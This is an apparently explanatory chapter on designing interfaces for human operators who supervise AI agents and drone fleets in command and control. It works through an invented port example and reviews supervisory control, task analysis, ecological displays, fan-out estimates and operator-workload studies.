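# Designing Interfaces for Human Operators Who Supervise AI Agents in Command and Control

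## Operators, AI agents and the parts of a supervisory console

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and equipment through which someone with authority directs forces or resources towards a goal. The term is military, but it also applies to air traffic control centres and coastguard operations rooms. The operator is the person at the console, whatever their rank or job title.

Operators used to direct other people or steer one machine by hand. Increasingly, they direct AI agents, which are software that chooses its own steps toward an assigned goal. Some agents steer drones, boats or ground robots. Others work only with information, searching sensor feeds, building plans or proposing actions. When an operator supervises several agents at once, the design of the console largely determines what they can notice, understand and correct.

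In an invented port, one operator works at night supervising eight unarmed camera drones and a planning agent. Each drone patrols a sector, such as the fuel jetty, the ferry terminal or the harbour entrance. Its onboard software picks the flight path, avoids the cranes and returns the drone to charge when the battery runs low. The planning agent, which runs on a server, assigns drones to sectors, fills the gap when one goes to charge, and proposes a response when something unexpected happens. The operator can accept, change or ignore the proposal, and can call out a patrol boat if someone needs to go and look. The port's command and control (C2) is the whole arrangement, including the operator, the boat's crew, the radios, the console and the rule about who may order the crew out.

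The operator gives the drones goals, watches them work and steps in when needed, but flies none of them by hand. Engineers call this way of managing automated systems supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was writing about it by 1967. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, explains the term by analogy with a human staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the supervisor. In supervisory control, a computer does both of the staff's jobs.

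Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps, and all five occur at the port. The operator plans (a tanker is unloading, so the fuel jetty needs closer cover tonight), instructs the planning agent, and monitors the result, making small adjustments. Sometimes the operator has to intervene, for example by pulling a drone off its patrol to inspect a boat. The operator also learns, perhaps that glare from the ferry terminal's lights sets off false detections, and plans the next night differently. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals, while learning feeds back into planning only at long ones, so a console that supports monitoring and adjusting well may do nothing to help the operator apply what they learn to later plans.

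The common operational picture (COP) is the shared, map-based display of where friendly, hostile and unknown things are and what state they are in. Definitions differ on how much of it must be common. Militerm's *COP*, an entry in an Estonian database of defence terms, gives two English definitions: one requires a single identical display for every command that shares it, and the other allows a picture tailored to each user as long as the underlying data are common. With an identical display, the patrol boat's crew would see the battery levels of eight drones, information they have no use for. A tailored display would show them less clutter, but they and the operator could be looking at different pictures while talking over the radio.

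Much of the picture consists of tracks. A track is the system's running record of one detected object's position, course and supposed identity. When the port's radar picks up a small boat near the harbour entrance, the system opens track 27 and marks the boat's identity "unknown".

A supervisory console should give the operator situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels: noticing what matters, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. At level 1, the operator has noticed track 27 and drone 5's low battery. At level 2, the operator understands that the boat's course leads to the fuel jetty and that drone 5 is the only drone watching the jetty. At level 3, the operator anticipates that the boat will arrive about a minute after drone 5 has left to charge. Every fact needed for level 3 may be on the screen while the operator is still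 at level 1, because someone has to combine the course, distance and battery reading.

### The five parts of a console

According to Sheridan and Hennessy, an ideal system would give its supervisor exactly the information that a particular decision needs, in the most understandable form. It would also draw attention to conditions that may call for action, and suggest courses of action or at least show the likely results of each. A typical console divides this work among five parts.

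| Part | The operator's question | In the port example |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Where is everything? | Eight drones, the patrol boat, the sector boundaries, and track 27 off the harbour entrance |
| Threat display | What could do harm, and how soon? | Track 27: unknown small boat, six minutes from the fuel jetty |
| Task status | What is each agent doing, and can it carry on? | Drone 5: watching the jetty, leaves to charge in five minutes |
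| Tasking controls | How do I change what they are doing? | Send drone 4 to identify track 27 |
| Feedback panel | Did my order get through, and what came of it? | Drone 4 has accepted and arrives in two minutes; drone 6 is moving to cover its sector |

Real consoles seldom divide neatly into five parts. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes a simulated command post in which a mission commander protects a political convoy crossing hostile territory while drones search ahead for missile threats. The main display is a map that also shows the threats and their ranges, the areas the drones have already scanned, and a timeline of planned strikes. A second display shows how well the drone operators are performing, what state the drones are in, and whether the communication links are up. The commander issues orders from a separate tabletop screen. If a drone has not identified a threat within 30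 seconds, the commander can use a fourth display to request the information and identify the threat manually. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) reports on a similar testbed, in which one commander monitors three 70-inch touchscreens and a 55-inch table.

Civil consoles have much the same parts on a smaller scale. *AgiPIX* (2026) presents a web application for supervising drones that inspect buildings from the inside. A fleet panel serves as the task status display, listing each active robot's connection, degree of autonomy and basic health. Each robot has a tab where the operator sets waypoints, inspection tasks and boundaries it must not cross, and switches explicitly between manual, assisted and autonomous control. For radiological surveys, the application adds a radiation map, on which hotspots take the place of threats. Another panel, which matches none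 of the five parts, can take in the operator's heart rate, skin response and eye movements and show a running estimate of mental load.

The central area of the search-and-rescue console in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) shows either the map, divided into search areas, or the enlarged camera view of a single drone. An operator who enlarges a camera view to examine a possible survivor therefore loses the large map. The system also has software that advises the operator. The designers put the software's advice and the drones' alerts in one tab, in different colours, to make them easier to see and tell apart.

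A convoy escort, a radiation survey and a search for missing people have little in common as missions, so the parts their consoles share probably reflect the job of supervising. This does not show that any of the layouts is good.

### Vehicles and software agents

The five parts developed around vehicles, which are comparatively easy to display. A drone is in one place at a time and has a speed and a battery level. Physics limits how far it can stray in the next minute. If it goes to the wrong jetty, the operator can see its icon there.

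The port's planning agent produces proposals, such as moving drone 6 to the harbour entrance and leaving the ferry terminal uncovered for ten minutes. No icon moves on the console to show that the agent has overlooked something. To judge a proposal, the operator needs to know which data the agent used, what it assumed about the ferry timetable and which alternatives it passed over.

Cummings, How and colleagues noted in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that automated planners are better than people at planning paths and allocating resources under time pressure, but can be brittle when events arise that they cannot handle. The operator is there largely to deal with those events, when the plan on the screen is also least trustworthy.

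Software agents can also work in teams. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a coordinating agent that splits a request into subtasks and assigns them to specialised agents, each with access to only part of the data and tools. One of these would combine radar detections, signal intercepts and intelligence reports to estimate how probable and how severe a threat is, and would present the chain of evidence with the estimate. A human would have to approve recommendations that affect weapons or operations. In October, Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that a task force at US Army Cyber Command had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents, including the network analysts.

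Checking a team like that is harder than checking its members. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) includes a scenario called "Three cooks, one broth", in which each agent optimises its own part of a problem and produces a valid output. An operator who inspected each output separately would find nothing wrong, even if the combined result was flawed. The same work also points out that supervision depends on recognising when a system is operating outside its competence, which is harder when its behaviour shifts over time or it can produce a very wide range of outputs. Early studies suggest that people who use software and web agents check selectively, using rules of thumb and trying to anticipate where problems will occur.

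Designers have not settled on a standard console for supervising AI agents. Commercial products rely on a chat window. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes the interface of Manus, a general-purpose agent that browses the web and operates a computer. The interface shows past tasks on the left, a conversation in the middle, and, on the right, a live view of the agent's screen with a replay dial and a progress checklist. A "Take Over" button gives the user direct control. As in the port console, the user can see task status (the checklist), assign tasks (the conversation) and get feedback (the live view). Manus has no equivalent of the port console's map or threat display, which would be a serious gap in an operations room, though it is tolerable for tasks such as planning a holiday.

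Air traffic control may offer a way to close some of that gap, because an air traffic agent's plans concern aircraft, which do have positions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes showing controllers only the agent's intended trajectory for each aircraft, the clearances ready for review, and any conflicts, each with a suggested fix. The agent's reasoning would stay hidden unless the controller asked for it. The developers have built prototypes but have not yet tested them with controllers.

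### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States is buying both kinds of agent in quantity. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) unveiled Agent Network on 25 June 2026. The department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's digital and AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors include Palantir, whose earlier command-and-control work underpins the Maven Smart System, the department's existing targeting software. The release states that Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets and that commanders stay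 in charge of every decision.

It gives no figures for how often the options are right or how long a commander needs to tell a sound one from an unsound one. The checking time matters as much as the accuracy, because if options arrive in seconds and each takes minutes to check, the commander can fall behind or check less. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme. The official was enthusiastic about agents in general but said that keeping track of how every one of them performs is a major challenge.

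For vehicles, the main effort is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a software programme that aims to let one operator direct a mixed fleet. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017) reports on an earlier prototype control station that teamed a single operator with several types of unmanned vehicle, but the funding is new. In January, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a partner in the challenge, wanted people to command in plain language and not by "clicking through menus". He also wanted the human always to keep a clear understanding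 of "what the system is doing and why". This second demand is harder to build for, and plain language helps much less with monitoring machines than with instructing them.

The department announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser as saying that the new capabilities cut operator workload. The department will not publish results until the challenge is complete, so the public cannot yet check his claim. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a planned new headquarters for the military's drone forces is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

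Fighter pilots will direct the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed jets. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer in the service, said of them on 1 December, "I think we risk drowning people in the data" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The Air Force has ordered two designs into production and plans to have at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032. It is unclear how many each pilot will direct. Past proposals ranged from three to eight, and the limit depends partly on factors other than the pilot.

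Cropsey's model for a solution was the phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. The comparison works for giving orders but is weaker for supervision, because a phone's owner rarely needs to know what the electronics are doing, while a pilot responsible for an armed aircraft sometimes does.

### Working through the interface

The port's operator sits in a room without windows. If the video from drone 5 freezes on dark, empty water, it looks just like live video of a quiet jetty. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy traced this problem to the fact that the supervisor "always sees and acts through the computer", and so may not know whether the computer is working closed-loop or open-loop. A closed-loop system senses the effects of its actions and corrects for them, while an open-loop system carries out its instructions without checking the results.

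A drone's reported movement and its planned movement can look identical on a screen. Suppose the operator sends drone 4 towards track 27, and its icon moves across the map. If the software draws the icon from positions that the drone reports, the movement is evidence that the drone is on its way. If the software draws it from the planned route, the icon will keep moving even after the drone has crashed into a crane.

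A supervisor can also mistake a correct action for an error. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that this will happen when a computer uses an ability the supervisor does not know about and does not explain the action. For example, if the planning agent moves drone 6 away from the ferry terminal for a good reason, an operator who cannot see that reason may send the drone back.

Adding more data to the screen does not solve the problem, as Cropsey's pilots would find. The software therefore has to select what to show, and the operator cannot easily see what it left out. If the port's system had classed track 27 as a fishing boat and kept it off the threat display, the operator would have seen nothing there to question.

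## Working out what the displays must show

Track 27 could also be missing from the threat display because nobody on the design team wrote down that the operator would need it. Designers try to prevent such gaps with cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what people must notice, know and decide to do a job. Analysts normally interview and watch people who already do the job, but a console that hasn't been built has no experienced users. *Generating Requirements for Futuristic Heterogeneous Unmanned Systems* (Nehme, Scott and colleagues, 2006) addresses this problem with a hybrid method that starts from a written scenario and the mission's goals.

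### From a scenario to a list of requirements

*Designing Decision and Collaboration Support Technology for Operators in Multi-UAV Operations Teams* (Almirao, da Silva and colleagues, 2007) applies the method to a team protecting a convoy. Three operators each supervise several drones that search for threats, and a mission commander oversees the operators. The analysis has five steps and produces a list of what the operators' displays must show or let them do.

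Analysts begin by dividing the mission into phases and listing the tasks in each. Almirao and colleagues focused on the phase in which the drones search, report possible targets and sometimes need new routes. They also listed what could go wrong, such as a malfunction, a lost radio link or a drone shot down. If nobody thinks of a situation at this point, the analysis will probably produce no requirements for it.

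The analysts next draw the event flow, a flowchart of the operator's work. Its blocks represent processes, yes-or-no decisions, and loops that repeat until something interrupts them. In the convoy case, the operator stays in a monitoring loop until a drone reports a possible threat, then decides whether the drone's image contains a target. If it does, the operator classifies the target and sends the details to a strike team. Every block has a code, such as D3 for the decision about the image, which the analysts reuse in later steps.

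For each event, the analysts then write down what the operator has to know at each of the three levels of situation awareness. When a drone reports a possible target, level 1 includes which drone found it, the camera's angle and range, and the recognition software's confidence. Level 2 includes the image itself and the time since detection. Level 3 includes the target's estimated distance from the convoy and the reach of its weapons. Level 3 is the easiest to neglect because sensors don't supply predictions, so somebody has to write software to calculate them.

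For the most complex decisions, the analyst draws a decision ladder, a diagram developed by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. It starts with the event that prompts the decision. The left side shows how the operator gathers and interprets information, and the right side shows the actions that carry out the choice. Rectangles stand for mental work or exchanges with the computer, and ovals for the knowledge that results. Beside each step, the analyst notes what the display must provide for that step.

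The steps in deciding to reroute a drone include noticing the commander's request, checking the limits on where and when the drone can fly, comparing routes, choosing one and sending it. Breaking decisions into steps this small revealed items that the awareness requirements had missed, including the fuel each candidate route would need and an alert when a message fails to get through.

The last step collects the requirements in one table that records which analysis each came from. Almirao and colleagues then matched the requirements to three screens, for the map, communications and tasking. For example, to show which ground the drones had already searched, they put a dark layer over the map that clears as a drone passes. Ideally, the layer would also darken again as the information aged. They could use the table to confirm that the screens were complete, but they had not yet run their planned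 user tests, so they could not confirm that operators would do better with the screens.

The method produces a lot of documentation. *Interface Design for Unmanned Vehicle Supervision through Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis* (Macbeth, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) applies it to one operator supervising a cargo drone and two scouts, and specifies 5 phases, 28 tasks, 91 blocks in the event flow and 50 awareness requirements. The paper also changes the decision ladder by giving a distinct shape to any step that a person would struggle to do without software, such as weighing many routes against fuel, weather and hostile forces under time pressure. Designers can then use the ladder to derive requirements for the software as well as the screen.

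### What drone crews told Cook and Smallman

Designers working from a written scenario still need input from people who know where the real work goes wrong. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems during 2012. Nearly all had experience as vehicle operators, sensor operators or mission commanders. The interviews ran in three stages, each building on the last.

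Six specialists first corrected a draft grid of these roles and four kinds of task: monitoring, detecting problems, assessing them and deciding what to do. The draft was made of sticky notes on butcher paper, so that people would feel free to rearrange it. Thirteen specialists from a drone manufacturer then coloured in each task on a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous, once for current practice and once for a supervisor about twenty years in the future. Finally, eight trainers from a US Air Force school said what a supervisor would need to know from software that detects anomalies.

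The manufacturer's specialists rated the vast majority of current tasks, including everything the mission commander does, as done entirely by people. They wanted software to take over much of the detecting and assessing in the future, with people keeping more of the deciding. A supervisor would then read fewer gauges but would need to be able to tell whether the software monitoring them was working.

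Complaints about existing consoles were more specific. "It feels like 90% of our training involves developing and teaching work-arounds," one pilot trainer said. Crews marked a reading's starting value on their screens with dry-erase markers so they could see how far it had moved. Each mark reveals a display requirement that the designers missed, the need to see change over time.

An alert on the Reaper, a large military drone, has a similar fault. It warns the pilot that the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. The aircraft will return to that altitude by itself if it is in a mode that puts speed first, but it won't if the speed lever in the control station is short of fully forward. The alert is the same in both cases, so the pilot has to look through several displays to tell which applies, even though the system already has the information needed to tell them apart.

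Cook and Smallman concluded that such consoles keep operators reacting to alerts, although operators want to spot trouble early. The Air Force trainers consistently wanted an anomaly's general type and severity always in view. They were willing to call up precise figures, such as how long a problem would last, only when they needed them. This division is helpful to a designer who is short of screen space.

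The interviewers' earlier research had found that people's intuitions about displays were unreliable, so they did not ask anyone to choose between display designs. They acknowledged that nobody yet does the job that future supervisors will do. The reports of current problems are therefore stronger evidence than the predictions about who should do what.

### Displaying the limits of the work

Ecological interface design starts from the limits that physical laws, equipment, rules and purposes place on the work, rather than from the operator's tasks. The designer draws these limits and the relations between them on the screen, so the operator can see them instead of calculating them from raw readings.

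The designer first builds an abstraction hierarchy, a map of the work with purposes at the top and equipment at the bottom. For the port, the top level would be keeping the harbour safe and open. The next level would be the balance between watching every sector and looking closely at one boat, followed by the functions of watching, identifying and intercepting, and finally the drones, batteries, radar and patrol boat. The designer can read up from drone 5's battery to see why it matters, or down from "identify unknown boats" to find the means of doing it.

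Kilgore and Voshell (2014), in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, applied the approach to mixed teams of uncrewed vehicles. In one of their examples, an automated planner sends a distant vehicle to a target when others are much closer. An ordinary map doesn't show why, so the operator has to click on each vehicle, read its speed and sensors in a pop-up window, and remember them for comparison. On Kilgore and Voshell's map, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and more solid the better its sensors suit the job. The planner's choice stands out as large and solid, and the operator can see at a glance whether another vehicle would have done as well.

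They also designed a fuel bar, in which a row of squares represents the whole tank. Some squares show the fuel each leg of the mission will use, others show the expected reserve, and a red line marks the minimum that safety rules require. When the operator considers an extra task, the bar shows the fuel it would use, and any squares that cut into the minimum turn red. The bar also updates when the operator changes the altitude or speed of a leg. Operators often do these fuel calculations in their heads and sometimes get them wrong.

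Kilgore and Voshell had not yet formally evaluated these displays. Better evidence comes from nuclear power. In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues compared ecological displays with conventional diagrams of the plant's equipment, using six licensed crews in a full simulator. The ecological displays gave crews a marked advantage in monitoring for unanticipated events but made no difference for other types of task.

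Burns, Jamieson and colleagues (2007) found much the same pattern in the operators' situation awareness. The ecological displays helped in emergencies beyond those the plant was designed for, where the crew had no procedure to rely on, but not where procedures existed. They recommended adding task-based displays for work that follows procedures. Six crews is a small sample. The benefit may also be smaller at a port, because operators can use known physics to predict how a reactor will behave, but not what the skipper of an unknown boat will do.

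Task-based design makes displays easier to check during development. Using the codes from the event flow, a designer can trace an item on the screen back to the decision it supports, and a tester can stage that decision and see whether the operator finds the item in time. It is harder to set a pass mark for how well a display helps with events nobody foresaw. But task-based design covers only the situations that the analysts imagined.

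A project can use both task analysis and work domain analysis. Jamieson, Miller and colleagues (2007) did this for a petrochemical process in *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design*. Each analysis revealed requirements that the other had missed, and the team built one display from the combined set. Doing both takes more work, but it seems worthwhile for at least the few decisions where a mistake would be serious.

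### One decision at the port

When a boat appears on the radar as track 27, the operator has to decide whether to pull drone 4 off its patrol of the harbour entrance to look at it. The boat is six minutes from the fuel jetty, and drone 5 leaves the jetty in five. The operator first needs the boat's position, course and speed, then has to work out that it isn't a scheduled vessel.

The options come next. Drone 3 is nearer to the boat but, in this version of the port, has no night camera. Drone 4 has a night camera and can be there in two minutes. Sending it would leave the harbour entrance unwatched until drone 6 arrives from the ferry terminal, which would then have no cover. The operator could also leave the patrols alone, or call out the patrol boat without waiting for a picture.

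Suppose the patrol boat needs three minutes to reach the jetty, and the operator needs half a minute to judge drone 4's picture. The time left for sending the drone is then:

6 − 3 − 2 − ½ = ½ minute

After 30 seconds, drone 4's picture will arrive too late to help the operator decide whether to call out the patrol boat. An ecological display should show this kind of relation, in this case as a countdown to the deadline.

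The same margin determines how fresh the data must be. A radar position that is ten seconds old has used up a third of it. If data age may use up only a tenth of the margin, the limit is three seconds. Data that changes more slowly can be older. The limits below are illustrative, and a real team would set its own based on its equipment and then test them.

| What must be on screen | Oldest acceptable | Where |
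|---|---|---|
| Track 27's position, course and speed | 3 seconds | Map |
| Time since a camera last covered each sector | 10 seconds | Map, as shading that darkens with age |
| Track 27's supposed identity, how sure the system is, and time since detection | 3 seconds | Threat display |
| Time until the boat reaches the jetty, and time left to send a drone | 3 seconds | Threat display |
| When drone 5 leaves the jetty | 10 seconds | Task status |
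| Whether the patrol boat is ready, and its time to the jetty | 10 minutes, with the time of the crew's last report | Task status |
| Each available drone's arrival time and night camera | 5 seconds | Tasking controls |
| Each available drone's remaining flying time after the detour | 30 seconds | Tasking controls |
| Which sectors each choice leaves unwatched, and for how long | 5 seconds | Tasking controls |
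| Whether drone 4 has accepted the order, and when it will arrive | 2 seconds | Feedback panel |
| Drone 4's picture, with capture time, camera angle and range | 1 second | Feedback panel, without covering the map |

The display shows the downsides of sending each drone beside the control that sends it, because the operator compares them there. It shows motor temperatures and exact battery voltages only when the operator asks for them. When an item passes its age limit, the display must mark it as old. Testers can also check the display against each row. For instance, they can freeze drone 4's video and check that a warning appears on the picture a second later.

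### How the list goes wrong

Many consoles have a separate window for each source of data. The port would have one for radar, one for drone video, one for batteries and one for the ferry timetable. This is convenient to build because each supplier can deliver its own window. Kilgore and Voshell criticised such "stovepiped views" for hiding relations between data sources, such as the combined effect of wind, altitude and engine speed on how long a vehicle can stay over its target. The Reaper's altitude alert has the same fault. The port's 30-second deadline depends on data from the radar, the drone and the patrol boat, so none of the windows would show it.

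Another mistake is to copy the requirements from single-vehicle piloting. Cook and Smallman noted that organisations tend to keep old displays even when they suit the new task badly. At the port, the supervisor would then have eight sets of flight instruments but no display showing which sector is unwatched. This mistake is easy to make because the available experts are pilots and their present console provides a ready-made list of requirements. Cook and Smallman guarded against it by wording each task as a goal. "Detect problems with the vehicle's health" remains a valid requirement whether a person or software reads the oil temperature, and the designer can then ask what the supervisor needs in either case.

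Teams also add agents after they have fixed the layout. According to Macbeth and colleagues, engineers typically write the planning algorithm first, and interface designers then have to support the operator with whatever information it produces. Their project reversed the order, with engineers designing the algorithm to supply what the display needed. They left the question of whether this gives better results to future work.

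The argument for their order is strong even without a trial. If the port's planning agent is added late, its proposals will probably end up in a pop-up window, away from the map and the countdown. If it outputs only the assignment it prefers, the designers will have to rebuild it to show how the alternatives would have compared.

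## Deciding how many agents one operator can supervise

The requirements list for the port set the number of drones at eight. Before drawing the screens, designers should check whether one person can supervise that many, because a console that works well for three drones can leave an operator unable to keep up with eight.

The usual check is fan-out, an estimate of how many agents one operator can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Olsen and Wood proposed an equation for it in *Fan-out*, their paper on people who operate several robots at once. Fan-out is higher when a robot can work alone for longer and needs less of the operator's time at each interaction.

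### The estimate and its correction

The calculation needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long an agent works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it once. While one drone works alone, the operator can attend to others. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of others, and adding one counts the original drone:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

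Suppose a port drone can patrol for 360 seconds before the operator has to spend 45 seconds checking its picture and adjusting its route.

360 ÷ 45 + 1 = 9

Eight drones would keep the port's operator busy for 360 of every 405 seconds, or 89% of the time, which leaves enough time for one more. But *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay under that level, the operator could supervise only six drones.

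The estimate also assumes that vehicles never wait for help. Nehme and Cummings (2007) explain in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that it holds only if vehicles need help one at a time and the operator always responds instantly to the right one. At the port, two drones will sometimes need help in the same minute.

Cummings and Mitchell's correction adds the average wait to the interaction time:

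fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a port drone waits 45 seconds on average before the operator gets to it, the result is:

360 ÷ (45 + 45) + 1 = 5

One operator can supervise eight drones by the first estimate but not by the second. The second would allow eight only if the average wait were about six seconds, which is hardly enough time to notice a message and find the right drone on the map.

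Cummings and Mitchell intended even the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a prediction. One reason for caution is that waiting time increases with the number of drones, because several are more likely to need help at once. A wait measured with four drones probably underestimates the wait with eight, so the design team should measure it at the fleet size it plans to use.

Neglect time depends on what the organisation will accept. If the port authority let a patrol go unchecked for ten minutes instead of six, the corrected fan-out would rise from five to seven without any change to the drones or the console.

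### Where the waiting comes from

Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays in a simulation. Twelve people each supervised four armed drones on a mission against air defences, in two half-hour sessions. The quieter session had 7 events that required a new plan, and the busier one had 13.

Some of the waiting was queueing, when a drone needed help while the participant was still helping another, and this averaged 35 seconds. Unnoticed events caused much longer waits, averaging 264 seconds. For example, a participant would forget to fire and leave a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. Unnoticed events accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. The researchers logged an event as unnoticed if a drone needed help and the participant was doing nothing else, so these figures may include time people spent thinking.

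Operators also need time to regain context. Someone who returns to drone 5 after several minutes with drone 2 has to remember what drone 5 was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this time from the rest of the interaction, which averaged about 80 seconds, so they counted it as interaction time. Nehme and Cummings list it as a kind of waiting. Either choice works as long as the designer does not count the same seconds twice.

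The schedule display had four versions, and three participants used each one. The plainest was a table of text, and another showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods ahead, with suggested fixes. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Interactions were shorter with the two more automated versions. But in the busier session, the version with warnings produced long queues. Its users became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods the software predicted, lost track of what the drones were doing, and then had several difficult replans to do at once. Accounting for waiting time cut the estimated fan-out by 36% with the most automated version and by as much as 67% with the others. Three people per version is too few to trust the exact percentages. Still, the backlog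 is a good reason to measure waiting time after adding any feature that shortens interactions.

A designer can work on each term separately, though most of the remedies have a cost.

| Term | What the interface can do at the port | The risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | Let the operator assign a whole sector, with limits, instead of a string of waypoints | The operator looks less often and finds faults later |
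| Interaction time | Open a drone's picture, its problem and the options together | The operator approves the first option without checking it |
| Queueing | Show when several drones will need attention together, so the operator can stagger their charging | Planning ahead draws attention away from the present |
| Unnoticed events | Mark each drone that needs help and show how long it has waited | Too many marks bury the urgent one |
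| Regaining context | Show what a drone was doing and what has changed since the operator last looked | The summary takes time to read |

### One commander and more than 100 robots

The largest fleets in the research come from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commanders of one team at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

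The commander wore a virtual reality headset showing a model of the town, and gave orders by calling plays, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software could choose suitable vehicles near the target, and the vehicles planned their own routes and returned when their batteries ran low. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

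On the main days of the study, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. A later shift had 140 real vehicles in the launch area, but two commanders shared them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, which its developers brought to the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

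Adams and colleagues fitted the commanders with a chest sensor and a microphone. An algorithm used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale up to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates reached that level, or about 3%. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts, and the longest spell lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, while a commander was trying to issue orders through a failing radio network.

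Overload seems to have depended more on what the commanders had to do than on how many vehicles they had. The shift with the highest rate of overload, 9% of estimates, had only 26 simulated vehicles, and a later shift that day with the same number had no overload. On the day of a VIP visit, one commander tried to get 91 real vehicles moving at once and keep them moving. During the 35 minutes that the visitors watched, 16% of the estimates showed overload.

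Both commanders said choosing individual vehicles by hand increased their workload. They had to do this when some vehicles were simulated and others were on the launch pad near the safety crew, because the software would assign either kind. One commander described being "stuck in the mud" at such times, with no attention left for the wider mission. A commander also recalled "flying blind" when tasking vehicles whose displayed positions were at least half a minute old.

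These results come from two people who had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Colleagues helped by swapping batteries, watching for safety in the field and telling the commander which plays to launch. The robots identified enemies and other objects by reading printed tags, so the commander rarely had to interpret an ambiguous picture. Adams and colleagues expected that workload would rise if recognition were less reliable.

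The workload figures are also incomplete, because no eye tracker would fit inside the headset. The researchers instead estimated visual workload, probably the largest part of the job, using an average from an earlier model. Stress may have pushed up other readings, because it raises heart rate and breathing. The study did not measure how much the commanders knew about their vehicles.

### FleetScape: 5, 10 and 15 drones

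A more recent experiment did test what operators knew. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed reality console for supervising drones that inspect buildings. The largest of its three main views is a "sandtable", a three-dimensional model of the site that shows the drones, their planned routes and the surfaces they have already scanned. A flat map gives a steady overview from above, and a status board lists each drone's condition and alerts as text. When the operator selects a drone, another panel shows its camera view and lets the operator fly it by hand.

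Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, used the console in a simulated city centre. Each supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute sessions, with the order varied between pilots. The drones had 532 points to inspect on five buildings. When a drone lost its GPS signal, it stopped and waited for the pilot. Three times in each session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilot about the mission and the drones. They scored the answers from 0 to 1.

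| Measure (average of six pilots) | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Nearly all the loss in awareness of drone status came between 5 and 10 drones. Awareness of the mission held up better on average. Pilots got better at saying which buildings had drones working on them (from 0.65 to 0.80) but worse at saying how many buildings had finished surfaces (from 0.85 to 0.58).

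Total coverage still rose as drones were added. The second group of five added 184 points, and the third added about 100. Part of the reason for the smaller gain may not be the pilots, because 15 drones covered about 90% of the available points and may have begun to run out of new ones to cover.

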